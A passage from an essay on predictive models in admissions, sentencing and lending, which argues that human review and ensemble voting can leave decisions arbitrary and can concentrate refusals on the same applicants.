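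However, an increase of one percentage point would be large in this setting. Among applicants whose scores differed, only about 4% got in when officers saw the lower score, so one more point would improve their chances by a quarter. The experiment is good evidence that officers didn't simply follow the scores, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter to a rejected applicant.

It also can't show why the effect was small. Officers may have used the scores while disregarding modest differences, or they may have largely ignored the scores. In the second case, human review protects applicants from arbitrary scores only because the scores barely affect decisions, and the university might do as well without them.

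The officers were experienced, had essays and recommendation letters to read, and received the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. The result may not hold in other settings. The same paper cites research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to impose longer sentences. The experiment also did not measure how often two officers would have disagreed about the same application. An institution that sends its contested cases to human reviewers needs to know how often they disagree, because the outcome may still depend on which reviewer happens to get the case.

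### Stable predictions that are still arbitrary

The main objection to all these technical methods is that they stabilise predictions without justifying the choices behind them. Long and colleagues average over random seeds, and Cooper and colleagues average over redrawn samples, but a prediction that is the same across all 101 models can still depend on how the developer cleaned the data. The methods also require new choices, such as a minimum self-consistency of 0.75.

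A developer can answer part of this objection by including more of the choices in the ensemble. Haghighat and colleagues drew their 25 models from five different types, and a developer could also vary how the data are cleaned. Someone still has to decide which alternatives are good enough to include. Some choices also shouldn't be averaged. Whether a new arrest should count as reoffending depends on what the court needs to know, so the developer should choose one answer and defend it. Averaging is better suited to choices like the random seed, where there is no reason to prefer one option over another.

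A second part of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose Ella would repay a loan, but 60% of all possible models would refuse her. If five lenders each train one model independently, the chance that all five refuse her is about 8%. If each lender instead takes a majority vote among 101 models of its own, the chance is about 90%. Voting has made it unlikely that she can get a loan by applying elsewhere.

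A lender could reply that voting usually makes fewer mistakes overall. That argument is strong for a decision that nobody else will repeat, but weaker in a credit market, where the remaining mistakes repeatedly affect people like Ella.

Voting also hides how close her case was unless the lender records the split. Learning that about 60 of the lender's 101 models voted against her would give her grounds to ask for a second look. If the lender tells her only that the ensemble gives the same answer every time, she may wrongly conclude that the evidence against her was strong.
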